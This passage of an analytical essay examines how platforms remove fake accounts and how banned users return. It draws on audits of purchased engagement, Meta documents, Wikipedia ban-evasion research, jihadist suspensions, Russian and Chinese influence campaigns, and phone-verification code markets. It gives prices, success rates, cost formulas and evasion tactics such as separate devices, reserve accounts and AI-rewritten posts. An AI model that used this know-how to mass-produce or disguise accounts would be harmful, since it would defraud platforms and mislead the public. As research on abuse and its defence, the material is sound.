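Other errors could make this estimate too high or too low. Some of the 100 million are pet profiles, which Meta has little reason to look for, so abusive accounts probably don't last as long as the calculation suggests. But a fake account that logs in once a week appears in the daily figure only one day in seven, and one that its operator is saving for later doesn't appear at all, so the real stock could be much larger than 100 million. Some fakes also leave the active stock without Facebook finding them, because their operators abandon them.

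A fraudster or AI agent that needs only one working account will care far more about *q* and the survivors' lifetime than about the 8-day average. If 1 in 100 attempts survives, a patient operator needs about 100 attempts and may then have an account for years. A careful operator would presumably need fewer, since crude scripts lower the average survival rate.

### Audits that buy fake engagement

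Because outsiders can't randomly sample Facebook's accounts, some buy fake activity and see how long it stays up. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has done this repeatedly. In one early round, it paid €300 for about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers, and identified 18,739 accounts that delivered them. Four weeks later, four in five of the purchases were still online.

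The researchers then reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and three weeks later more than 95% of the reported accounts were still active. This result is more damaging than the first, since the platforms no longer had to find the accounts themselves. A high proactive rate looks much less impressive if few user reports lead to removal.

In the 2024 round, NATO StratCom COE found only minor progress on most platforms since 2022 and speculated that European regulation had made little difference to the detection of bought engagement. Platforms still differed considerably in how easily the researchers could register accounts.

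In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts report on the 2025 round, in which the centre bought engagement on seven networks between September and November. According to PPC Land, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, follows and other reactions for about €252. After four weeks, most of the platforms had left the majority of the accounts and their activity in place. The Russian network VKontakte did best, removing 96% of the accounts the researchers had identified.

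These results give a rough test of the 8-day average. If all fakes faced the same risk of removal every day and lasted 8 days on average, only about 3% would survive for four weeks. If more than half survive that long, the average under the same assumption must be above 40 days. The audit's figure covers most of the seven platforms rather than Facebook alone, so it can't confirm or refute Facebook's average. But we would expect such a figure if platforms delete crude accounts in minutes and leave better ones up for months.

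The audits are biased in the opposite direction from the removal counts. Sellers can deliver only with working accounts, so the researchers never see the ones that were blocked at sign-up. The purchased accounts also did fairly harmless things, such as liking a post, and a platform might react faster to an account that sent fraudulent messages. A like that stays online may also have little effect if the platform ignores it when deciding what to show people.

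Meta can be right that it removes most fake accounts within minutes even though, as the NATO researchers found, anyone can buy thousands that last a month. Meta's claim is mostly about failed attempts, and the researchers studied the ones that succeeded. The audits are the bigger problem for the suppression view.

VKontakte's result also suggests that weak removal isn't inevitable. Its sellers may have used worse accounts, but a platform's removal rate depends partly on how many honest users it is willing to inconvenience and how much money it is willing to lose.

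### How strict a platform chooses to be

Internal Meta documents show that choice in unusual detail. Reuters described them in articles from November and December 2025, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents concern advertisers, who pay Meta, so they don't show how Meta treats ordinary fake accounts.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95% probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold could keep advertising, but Meta charged them more to win its ad auctions, a surcharge it called "penalty bids".

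If the software correctly rates 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudsters, 900 of them are fraudsters and 100 are honest businesses. The 95% rule lets all of them keep their accounts. A threshold below 90% would remove the 900 fraudsters but also wrongly ban the 100 honest businesses.

The threshold implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, and *L* the loss from banning an honest customer. A ban is worthwhile when

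*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when *L* is 19 times *H*, so the rule makes sense if one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. Meta may not have reasoned this way, and the surcharge reduces the harm from the fraudsters who stay. But 19 to 1 is very generous to suspects when fraud victims can lose their savings, and those losses don't appear as a cost in Meta's financial accounts.

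Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times, and some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take measures that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. A 2023 document indicates that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of fraudsters messaging them. The NATO researchers found a similar rate when they reported fake accounts.

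Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He defended the penalty bids, saying tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue after Meta introduced them. He also said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

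Stone's reply disputes Meta's motives more than it disputes the 95% threshold, and there are legitimate reasons to set a high bar. In July 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's automated systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that appeals often went to more AI. Meta's figures suggest about 9% of the content it removed from Facebook in the first half of 2026 didn't break the rules. If removals of fake accounts were wrong that often, Facebook would have closed about 100 million genuine accounts in the last quarter of 2025. The true rate is surely much lower, because mass registrations are easy to recognise. Still, each count of "fake" accounts includes some mistakes.

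The best evidence that strictness matters comes from Meta's advertising business in China. Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue there came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In 2024 it set up a dedicated team with tougher enforcement tools, and by the end of the year the share had fallen to 9%. According to the documents, Meta then asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%, and many of the banned ads came from new agencies.

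Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Other things may have changed in those months, but the share fell by half within six months of the crackdown and rose most of the way back within months of its end. Meta evidently knew how to remove more of these advertisers, and new ones soon replaced them when it let up.

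## How often banned users return and how often they are recognised

When Meta relaxed its enforcement in China, new advertisers soon replaced the ones it had banned. Some may have been the same people under new names. Removal counts can't show whether they were, because they record accounts rather than people.

To see the difficulty, let *r* be the share of banned users who come back, and *d* the share of those returners whom the platform recognises. The platform can count only the returners it recognises. As a share of everyone it banned, they come to

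*r* × *d*

If that figure is 10%, it could be that a tenth of the banned users returned and the platform caught them all, which would fit the suppression view. It could also be that every banned user returned and the platform caught only a tenth of them, which would fit the turnover view.

### Banned editors on Wikipedia

The most detailed evidence comes from Wikipedia, whose moderators record people they have caught running several accounts. For *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), Niverthi, Verma and Kumar turned those records into a dataset of parent and child accounts.

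In March 2021 the records held 19,395 groups of accounts, each of which moderators had traced to one operator. Merging the groups that shared accounts left 18,707. The researchers then ordered each group's accounts by creation date and looked for a ban followed by a new account. They counted two accounts as parent and child only if the parent's ban was the last one before the child was created and the child was the next account created after that ban. This prevented them from pairing one ban with several new accounts.

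The method produced 32,661 pairs. The researchers used only the first pair from each group, 8,551 in all, to keep very persistent people from dominating the data. So fewer than half of the groups contained a clear case of evasion, and those that did averaged nearly four recognised returns each.

Niverthi and colleagues compared the parent accounts with 55,027 other banned accounts that had no known successor. The medians are far apart:

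| | Banned users who later evaded | Other banned users |
|---|---|---|
| Time active before the ban | 18 days | 4 hours |
| Edits | 15 | 3 |
| Different pages edited | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between edits | 7 hours | 3 minutes |

The evaders also swore less, used about half as many sexual words and seldom chose offensive usernames. They seem more like people with a cause, who had put some work into the site and wanted to continue, than like casual vandals.

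But part of this contrast may arise because some returning users are easier to recognise than others. An account that lasts four hours and makes three edits leaves very little to match with a later one. If the same vandal came back the next day, a moderator might ban the new account without asking who was behind it, and the data would count the two accounts as different people, with no ban evasion.

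Half of the known evaders opened their new account within about five days of the ban, though some waited far longer. The typical child account then lasted three and a half days. This reduces *T* in the earlier formula from 18 days to 3.5, so an evader who wanted to keep one account open would need about five times as many replacements, which is a real burden for people editing an encyclopedia by hand.

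In 32% of the pairs, however, the child account lasted longer than its parent. These more successful evaders picked usernames less like their old ones and cut down on swearing. They kept to the same subjects and returned to their old pages slightly more than the less successful evaders did.

### Software that looks for returners

Niverthi and colleagues then tested whether software could spot evasion at three moments. They used logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum of an account's features into a probability. Some features described timing, such as when the account opened and how long it lasted. Others described the account's edits or language, including sentiment and overlap in vocabulary. They left out usernames because an evader can easily change them.

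The researchers measured performance on most of the tests by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen evader higher than a randomly chosen non-evader. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The model predicted at the time of the ban whether the user would return, and scored 0.78. Editing history contributed most, scoring 0.72 by itself, while language scored 0.56 and timing did no better than chance.

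The second test came after a new account's first three edits, about half the number a typical ban-evading account makes before moderators catch it. The model compared the new account with a banned one and scored 0.85 at telling whether it belonged to the banned user or an honest newcomer.

In the third test, moderators had already caught the new account misbehaving, and the model had to distinguish returning users from unrelated troublemakers. It scored 0.90. The researchers also had the model rank about 50 banned accounts by how likely each was to be the parent of a known child. The true parent was in the top five 99% of the time and usually came first.

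These are good scores, but a moderator relying on them could still flag far more honest users than evaders. In the second test there were about 57 honest newcomers for every evader. An AUC of 0.85 is consistent with a threshold that catches 70% of evaders and also flags 17% of honest users. Out of 1,000 new accounts, about 17 would belong to evaders. At that threshold, the software would flag about 12 of them, along with about 167 honest users.

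That calculation compares each newcomer with just one banned account. In practice, nobody would know which banned account to check, so a system would have to compare each newcomer with thousands, with a new chance of error each time. The ranking test was also easier than real use, because the true parent was always on the list. The researchers recommend that moderators use such tools only for egregious cases and never punish anyone on suspicion alone, which seems right given these numbers.

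### The evaders nobody caught

Moderators found and banned every child account in the Wikipedia data. Anyone who returned unnoticed is either missing from the data or in a comparison group, mislabelled as a non-evader or even as an honest user. So we can't estimate *r* or *d* from this study.

Dividing the 8,551 evaders by all the banned accounts in the comparison gives 13%, but this ratio reflects the researchers' filters and does not measure how often banned users return. The researchers started from more than 1.3 million banned accounts and filtered out nearly all of them to get a clean comparison group.

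The dataset also makes linking accounts look easier than it is. Moderators presumably connected many of these accounts because the accounts edited the same pages in the same way, so a model trained on those connections will learn that returners behave this way. Its high scores show that software can reproduce the moderators' judgement with little effort. Moderators may never have caught evaders who took up a new subject, so the scores don't measure how well the model would detect them.

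The study also deliberately excluded people who returned after a ban and behaved well. A ban has arguably worked if it leads a vandal to come back as a polite editor, even though the vandal evaded it.

Others prepare replacement accounts before they are banned. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to let them age and use them later. An operator with such a reserve doesn't need to register a new account after a ban. The Wikipedia method counts a replacement account only if it was opened after the original was banned, so it would miss this operator's return, as would a platform that watched only new sign-ups.

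One published figure bears on *d*. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit statistics from 2020 in which moderators identified only 10% of ban evaders. These moderators are volunteers who can't see private details such as network addresses, though the company can. Reddit could only have counted evaders that somebody recognised, so the moderators' true share was lower if the company missed any. The figure is old and comes from one site, but it suggests that people who judge by visible behaviour alone miss most banned users who return.

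### Linking accounts by device, payment and writing

Private data help a great deal in linking accounts, but less so when the accounts are new. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025) describes a system that combines "hard" links between accounts, such as a shared phone number, with weaker "soft" ones. Adding the soft links doubled the system's coverage. But it could not detect accounts with no links to any other, and it had difficulty grouping new accounts with only a few links. This is a problem for catching ban evaders, whose accounts are new by definition.

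Shared details can also link accounts that belong to different people. Families share phone numbers, and a fraudster in an internet café uses the same machine as dozens of honest customers. *FENCE* (2023) describes a system for catching people with several accounts in online fantasy sports, where the same problem arises. Duplicate accounts there form dense clusters of connections while honest users have few, but a household sharing one tablet can look like a small ring of cheats.

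Evaders in a hurry are easier to link to their earlier activity because they tend to change only what the company rejected. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment fraud, describes one payer who switched to a new card after a refusal but kept the same device and network address. In the cluster of payment histories where evasion was most common, the typical next attempt came within five minutes, compared with almost 23 hours elsewhere. A refused payment isn't a banned account, but the temptation to change one thing and quickly try again must be similar.

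Professionals take more care to avoid being recognised. One Iranian influence network that Meta removed in 2026 gave each of its media brands separate operators and devices, hid its network addresses and kept reserve accounts. Meta also found a Russian network after a tip from OpenAI, so companies can sometimes link accounts across services. Nobody knows how many careful networks escaped detection.

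A service that has no private data to use can still try to link accounts by how people write and whom they talk to. *User Identity Linkage in Social Media Using Linguistic and Social Interaction Features* (2023) tested this on accounts connected with abuse and terrorism, in English and Arabic, and reports that its method linked accounts effectively in both languages.

AI-written text should make returning users harder to recognise by their writing. Niverthi and colleagues trusted language more than usernames because disguising one's writing takes mental effort. That was reasonable at the time, but an evader can now have a model rewrite every post. The Wikipedia data predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how much this signal has weakened.

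The pages an account edits are a better clue to a returning user than its writing style. Overlap here is the number of words or pages two accounts had in common, divided by the number that either had used or edited. For vocabulary, accounts run by the same person scored 0.118 and unrelated accounts 0.046, a ratio of less than three to one, and some of that shared vocabulary probably comes from the subject rather than the writer. For edited pages, the scores were 0.12 and 0.0001. An evader who goes back to the same obscure article therefore gives himself away even if a model has rewritten his prose.

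Meta's 2026 report offers some support for this. Every covert influence network in the report used generative AI in some form, and Meta found all of them through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. AI-written content therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will escape detection. It may still have helped other networks that Meta didn't find, and Meta calls the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite".

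### What suspended Islamic State supporters lost

Banned users who return unrecognised may still be worse off because of the ban. The best evidence comes from Twitter's campaign against Islamic State supporters, but two studies of it from the same summer reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Berger and Perez, who found that returning users rarely regained their reach, worked from a list of fellow supporters that one enthusiast maintained. They checked it from June to October 2015, including a month of almost daily checks. An average account had 300 to 400 followers. In late August and September, about 1.8% of the list disappeared each day, mostly through suspension. If every account had faced that risk, the average lifetime would have been

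1 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 56 days

The accounts' true lifetime was probably shorter, because the checks missed accounts that opened and closed between them, and the list included some people who weren't supporters and were at little risk of suspension. Lifetimes also varied enormously. Twitter suspended the list's owner every day for the first few days of daily monitoring.

Berger and Perez's finding about lost followers rests on four users. They chose these four because they had the most accounts under one display name, which made them the most heavily punished people on the list and the easiest to recognise. All four ran several accounts at once for at least part of the time, but they still lost followers. The declines are convincing for these four, but an ordinary supporter whom Twitter suspended once may have had a very different experience.

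Wright, Denney and colleagues (2016), in *Resurgent Insurgents*, studied a much larger sample of 1,920 English-language jihadist accounts. They attributed accounts to the same person if their names, biographies or locations were nearly identical. The suspended accounts they could analyse belonged to 757 people, of whom 114, or 15%, had more than one. (The paper gives 10.7% because it divides the 114 people by the number of suspended accounts.) Those 114 people had an average of 3.71 suspended accounts each, about 40% of the total.

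This figure is also *r* × *d*, because anyone who returned under a new name and biography was counted as a new person. Some of the duplicates were backup accounts that their owners had opened before any suspension. The 15% could therefore be above or below the true rate of return.

These repeat users' accounts gained a median of 43.8 followers a day, compared with 8.37 for everyone else. At that pace, a returning user would reach 350 followers in 8 days, while an ordinary account would need six weeks. Wright and colleagues argue that old comrades quickly recognise and follow a returning user, and conclude that suspension disrupted jihadists less than people thought.

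That gap may be overstated. The researchers divided each account's follower count by its age. If accounts grow quickly at first and then level off, young accounts will seem to grow faster than old ones, and returners' accounts were presumably younger. The sample also included an account only if more than a tenth of the accounts already in the sample followed it, so a returner whose friends never found him would probably have been left out. Accounts with 1,000 followers or more were excluded too, so the sample provides little evidence about the prominent users who had most to lose.

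The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A supporter with 350 followers, most of them friends, could plausibly regain that following in a week or two, while a propagandist with 2,000 would need about 46 days, even at the faster rate at which returning users gained followers. Twitter was also watching prominent users most closely.

Neither study gives evidence that accounts were scarce. Berger and Perez describe supporters who created accounts in bulk and gave them to prominent users who had been suspended. One supporter claimed to have more than 52,000 in stock. Others took over abandoned accounts.

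A banned user who wanted his followers to find him again, however, had to be recognisable, which also helped his opponents find him. The list's owner kept returning under the same name with a new serial number. By early 2016, opponents of Islamic State were searching for that name to find accounts to report, and he no longer had a lasting presence on Twitter. An operator who doesn't need an audience can avoid being found this way by making new accounts that don't resemble the banned one.

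### Movement to other services

An Islamic State supporter who disappears from Twitter may have gone elsewhere. Macdonald, Grinnell and colleagues (2019) note that much of the group's community-building moved to other platforms after the suspensions, particularly to the messaging service Telegram. If people left because Telegram was better, the decline on Twitter is weak evidence about the effect of bans.

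The timing gives this explanation some support. Telegram introduced public broadcasting channels in September 2015, and Islamic State was using one within four days, according to Berger and Perez. By November its official Arabic channel had more than 16,000 followers. Most of the collapse on Twitter came later. The George Washington University Program on Extremism studied about 846,000 tweets from 1,782 English-language accounts of Islamic State supporters, and describes Twitter as their preferred platform until 2016.

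But if Telegram was simply a better alternative, it should have attracted other jihadists too. The rival groups in *Disrupting Daesh*, whose accounts Twitter suspended much less, mostly stayed on Twitter, as Maura Conway, one of the researchers, said in VOX-Pol's *Research Finds Social Media Disruption Impacting on Islamic State Propaganda*. So suspensions probably helped to push Islamic State supporters off Twitter, even if Telegram also attracted them.

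Islamic State supporters who moved to Telegram reached fewer people. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Telegram blocked 78 Islamic State channels within days, and supporters retreated to private groups of at most 1,000 members that outsiders couldn't search for. One supporter complained that hardly anyone from the general public followed such channels, and urged others to go back to Twitter and Facebook. Lakhani and Conway, in *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated*, accept that fewer people saw the propaganda, but warn that the smaller Telegram community might be more committed and therefore more dangerous.

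A 2021 study that Niverthi and colleagues cite found a similar pattern among people who joined Gab, a smaller network, after Twitter banned them for toxic behaviour. They became more active there but lost their audience. Whether that counts as success depends on the ban's purpose. A ban protects the public from a recruiter quite well, but does much less to limit what the recruiter's existing followers might do.

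### State-linked campaigns that keep coming back

State-linked campaigns are a harder test of bans than volunteer efforts, because contractors are paid to keep opening accounts when volunteers might tire of it. The two best-known state-linked campaigns have both continued despite years of removals.

Spamouflage is a long-running campaign that promotes the Chinese government. Calma reported in *Facebook cracks down on global disinformation campaign* that Meta removed 7,704 of the campaign's Facebook accounts and 954 of its Pages in August 2023 and linked it to Chinese law enforcement. The campaign had been shifting towards smaller platforms since 2019, and few real people followed it. Bans on the large platforms may have caused the shift and kept the following small, but dull propaganda could also explain the small following, and removal figures can't show which explanation is right.

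More is known about Doppelganger, a Russian campaign named for its imitations of real websites. Meta first reported it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow-based contractor. By late 2024 the operators had largely stopped trying to build an audience. They ran huge numbers of crude advertisements from disposable accounts, and Meta says its systems usually blocked the advertisements before anyone saw them.

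In late January 2026 the advertisements suddenly stopped. In March they returned with the same tactics but a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. By late May the operators were targeting France and Germany again. A researcher who checked in February might have concluded that the bans had worked.

Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger had started smaller and more careful campaigns. The first three rows below are from these organisations, which include ANO Dialog, founded by the Moscow city government. The last two are other Russian-linked networks that Meta removed in the same period.

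| Network | Facebook and Instagram accounts removed | Pages removed | Accounts following its Pages | Accounts following it on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency, targeting the EU and Ukraine | 14 | 7 | 1,300 | not given |
| ANO Dialog, targeting Armenia | 38 | 13 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| ANO Dialog, targeting Moldova, the US and others | 83 | 58 | 8,000 | 900 |
| Freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russians | 14 | 24 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
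| Russian operators targeting Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | 24 | 64,600 | no accounts removed |

Meta argues that steady pressure forces the operators to keep changing, which lowers the quality of their work and limits its reach. The three offshoots fit that argument fairly well, since they had about 30,000 followers in total, or fewer if some people followed more than one.

The last row fits it badly. Some of those operators were suspected of earlier ties to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation that closed in 2023, and their network overlapped with one that Meta had exposed in 2024. So experienced people apparently came back and attracted tens of thousands of followers with 16 accounts. They spent about $27,600 on advertisements, and some of their followers may have been fake, so the follower count probably overstates their appeal. But they clearly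 weren't starting from nothing each time, because they kept their experience when a ban closed their accounts.

Meta says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The terrorist organisation behind the roughly 9,000 removals mentioned earlier, which is active in Syria, Iraq and several other countries, is an example. Changes in enforcement on other platforms dislodged its propagandists in 2024 and early 2025, and they tried to re-establish themselves on Facebook and Instagram, using channels elsewhere to send followers to each new account.

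Meta removed about 1,100 accounts and other assets in December 2024 and another 4,300 during a two-week push in February 2025. It carried out further rounds of removals into early 2026. Between rounds, it ran software that recognised new accounts by the signals members used to show sympathisers their allegiance. The members faced the same problem as the owner of the Twitter list.

Meta says it saw members complaining about how difficult their daily work had become, and that some wanted to move the network elsewhere. That resembles what Berger heard from the Islamic State supporters on Twitter a decade earlier. But Meta doesn't report how many of the group's accounts were open between rounds of removals or how many people they reached, so outsiders can't tell how much the removals reduced the group's presence. After more than a year of removals, the group was still trying to return.

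## What a replacement account costs

An operator whose account is banned has to open or buy another. Phone verification has been the most expensive of the ordinary sign-up checks on many large services, so researchers usually start with the price of a verification code when they estimate what a fake account costs.

### The market in phone codes

Platforms turned to phone numbers partly because email addresses were almost free. Most people have only one or two numbers and pay a bill for each, so platforms assumed that a text-message check would limit each person to one account per phone, as the security firm Trend Micro explains in *Can You Rely on OTPs?*. A spammer who wanted a thousand accounts would then need a thousand phone numbers.

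But an operator needs each number only long enough to receive one text. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards in banks called SIM farms, or use virtual numbers that exist only in software, and charge customers for each code. Anton Dek told the University of Cambridge that one card can be used for hundreds of services. Sellers recover the card's cost on popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, so they can profit even when they sell a code for an obscure shopping site very cheaply.

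*Your Code is 0000* (2023) examined disposable phone numbers, which let people receive texts without using their own number. People mostly used them to get around phone checks, and the number of messages connected with creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments sent codes to these numbers.

The i Paper's article *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) reports that thousands of Britons use temporary numbers to protect their privacy when they shop online or use dating apps. The price of a code therefore reflects some legitimate demand too.

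### The Cambridge index

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek and three colleagues describe the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which they built to track this market. It records the daily price of a phone verification for 197 countries and more than 500 services.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The index includes only sellers that published their prices and stock in a form software could collect and whose codes were similar in quality to other sellers' codes. The methodology page lists five selected sellers, while the university's announcement describes four in use at a time and others in reserve.

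These rules favour cheap bulk sellers that show their prices publicly. The index excludes the second most visited site because it catered to retail customers, charged more and hid its prices behind a login. So the index is a reasonable guide to what a competent bulk buyer would pay, but a first-time buyer might pay more.

COTSI also weights its averages by the number of codes for sale. If one seller has 900,000 codes at $0.05 and another has 100,000 at $1, the average is about $0.15, even if most customers buy the $1 codes because they work better.

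The table gives averages for the year from July 2024 to July 2025. The figures for Germany, Malta and Turkey come from The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?*

| Type of code | Average price |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Grindr or Shopify, all countries | $0.08 |
| X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, all countries | $0.11 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
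| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Russian number, all services | $0.08 |
| British number, all services | $0.10 |
| American number, all services | $0.26 |
| German number, all services | $0.63 |
| Maltese number, all services | $2.18 |
| Turkish number, all services | $2.54 |
| Australian number, all services | $3.24 |
| Japanese number, all services | $4.93 |

WhatsApp codes may be expensive because WhatsApp is good at rejecting fakes, or because its users can see each other's numbers. The top half is therefore not a reliable ranking of how well each service defends itself.

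COTSI also covers Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, so sellers offer codes for the kinds of account that an AI agent would need.

A verification code doesn't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the gap to virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, whereas numbers on physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. If each code costs $0.10 and the buyer pays for failures, a verified account costs about $0.48 from the first seller and $0.11 from the second. Some platforms also ban the network address used in a failed registration, so the buyer can lose more than the price of the code.

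### Prices before elections

The Cambridge team also looked at prices for eight services in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of Telegram codes rose by an average of 12% and the price of WhatsApp codes by 15%. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for the other six services, which included Facebook and X.

They suspect influence operations, which need local numbers only on the two messaging services. But prices may also rise because platforms or phone companies get stricter before a vote, which would shrink supply. Sales figures would help separate the two explanations, since higher demand should raise sales and lower supply should reduce them, but COTSI records only prices and stock on offer.

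Demand for local numbers plausibly grows before elections, but we can't tell from the prices who is buying. Dek thinks states often use their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work to this market.

The increase is also too small to deter anyone seriously trying to influence an election. A 15% rise in the average WhatsApp price would cost a campaign about $150 more for a thousand codes.

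### How prices reacted when platforms hit back

The best evidence on how enforcement affects prices is more than a decade old. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was $0.04 per account. Sellers filled 70% of orders within a day, often from stock, and the typical account was a month old when they sold it.

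Even weak sign-up checks raised the price somewhat. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of the sellers' attempts failed, but they kept trying until enough succeeded. Phone checks seemed to raise the price more. Twitter didn't require them, but sellers advertised phone-verified Facebook accounts for $0.45 to $1.50 each, compared with $0.10 for those without phone verification.

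The researchers then found several million more accounts by looking for patterns in how the sellers named and registered them. Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered. Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered 14,067 more from ten of the sellers, and 90% were suspended on arrival. "All of the stock got suspended", one seller told them. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879, and only 54% were suspended on arrival.

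Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in the advertised price, but with only one in ten accounts working, a buyer paying $0.04 each would pay $0.40 per working account. Twitter had raised the real price about tenfold, but two weeks later it was under $0.09. Some sellers replaced dud accounts for free, so they bore part of the cost.

For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts at $85 to $500 per thousand. All of them worked when delivered, but Google disabled 68% within a month.

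During the study, prices for cheaper accounts fell by 30 to 40%, while prices for accounts above $150 per thousand held steady. Sellers had found free internet phone numbers, so passing the phone check no longer cost them much. In January 2014, Google blocked some of those numbers and limited others to verifying one account each. Prices for the cheaper accounts then returned to their earlier level, a rise of roughly 43 to 67% from the low.

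In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts, which showed that the sellers were still selling. Only 12% of the new accounts used the phone carrier that 80% of the earlier ones had used, and some used internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

Twitter destroyed the sellers' stock of accounts, which they could rebuild by the same methods. Google took away a cheap input, so each new account cost more to make until the sellers found a substitute. Two episodes can't establish a general rule, and Google only reversed an earlier drop in price. Still, I expect cutting off cheap inputs to have a longer-lasting effect than purging finished accounts.

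Limiting how many accounts a phone number can verify also makes it more expensive to create accounts in bulk, while an honest person with one account pays nothing extra. Maleki and colleagues used the prices from the Google study to model an operator who verifies 60 accounts with SIM cards that cost $0.42 each. The operator pays $5.38 in total if each card can verify five accounts, and $8.74 if Google allows only three per number. A family that shares one phone might run into the limit, though.

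### Closing the suppliers

Companies and police also go after the people who sell accounts and codes. This clearly reduces supply for a while, but there is little evidence that it raises prices.

The biggest case by number of accounts is a Vietnam-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-1152. Microsoft estimated in *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023) that the group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. Even if it earned $10 million, that would be little more than a cent per account. Microsoft went to court and seized the group's websites in December 2023, hoping to raise criminals' "cost of doing business".

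According to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*, sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%. That is close to the share of sign-ups Microsoft had been identifying as abusive, so most abusive registrations may have stopped for a time. But Microsoft was already suspending the accounts it identified, so the number of working fake accounts probably fell less than the number of attempts did.

A Microsoft lawyer said that Storm-1152's activity stayed near zero "for quite some time". The group then returned with a new website, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024. So Storm-1152 was back within about seven months, having recovered much more slowly than the Twitter sellers did. Microsoft gives no prices, so we can't tell whether rival sellers charged more in the meantime.

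In October 2025, police from Austria, Estonia and Latvia, backed by Europol, arrested seven people in an operation against a supplier of phone numbers, CyberScoop reported. They seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 active SIM cards. The service had supplied numbers to people in more than 80 countries. If each card could verify one account on each of 200 services, the seized cards could have verified 8 million accounts.

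That is a lot, but sellers in the Cambridge index keep millions of codes in stock. The *Science* paper's year of price data ended before these arrests, so it can't show whether prices rose afterwards.

Buyers who lose one source of numbers can switch to another. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for third parties, sellers withdrew Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. At the index's average prices, a spammer who switched from Russian numbers to British ones would pay $0.10 instead of $0.08. The law would be a bigger obstacle for someone who needed a Telegram account that looked Russian.

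Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. The average British price of $0.10 covers the year to July 2025, so it provides almost no evidence of the law's effect. The i Paper found Russian and Chinese firms still offering British numbers in September 2026, though prices may have risen by then. Enforcement is still developing. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes a trial in which a phone company and the National Crime Agency shared intelligence to locate and disrupt the farms.

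### The daily bill for 1,000 accounts

These prices can now go into the earlier formula for the cost of staying on a platform. Suppose an operator wants to keep 1,000 accounts live, half of its attempts succeed, and each account lasts seven days. It needs about 143 new accounts a day, which takes 286 attempts. At $0.10 an attempt, the daily bill is

1,000 × $0.10 ÷ (0.5 × 7) ≈ $29

At $5 an attempt, roughly the price of a Japanese code, the bill is about $1,430 a day, or more than half a million dollars a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

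| Assumption changed | Daily cost of 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|
| None ($0.10 an attempt, half succeed, seven-day lifetime) | $29 |
| Accounts last 26 days | $8 |
| Only 21% of attempts succeed | $68 |
| Accounts last one day | $200 |
| Each attempt costs $1.02, the WhatsApp average | $291 |
| Each attempt costs $5 | $1,430 |

The average lifetime of about 26 days is an estimate based on the Google study, in which 68% of accounts were gone within a month. It assumes that every account faced the same risk each day. Accounts that were sending spam probably didn't last as long.

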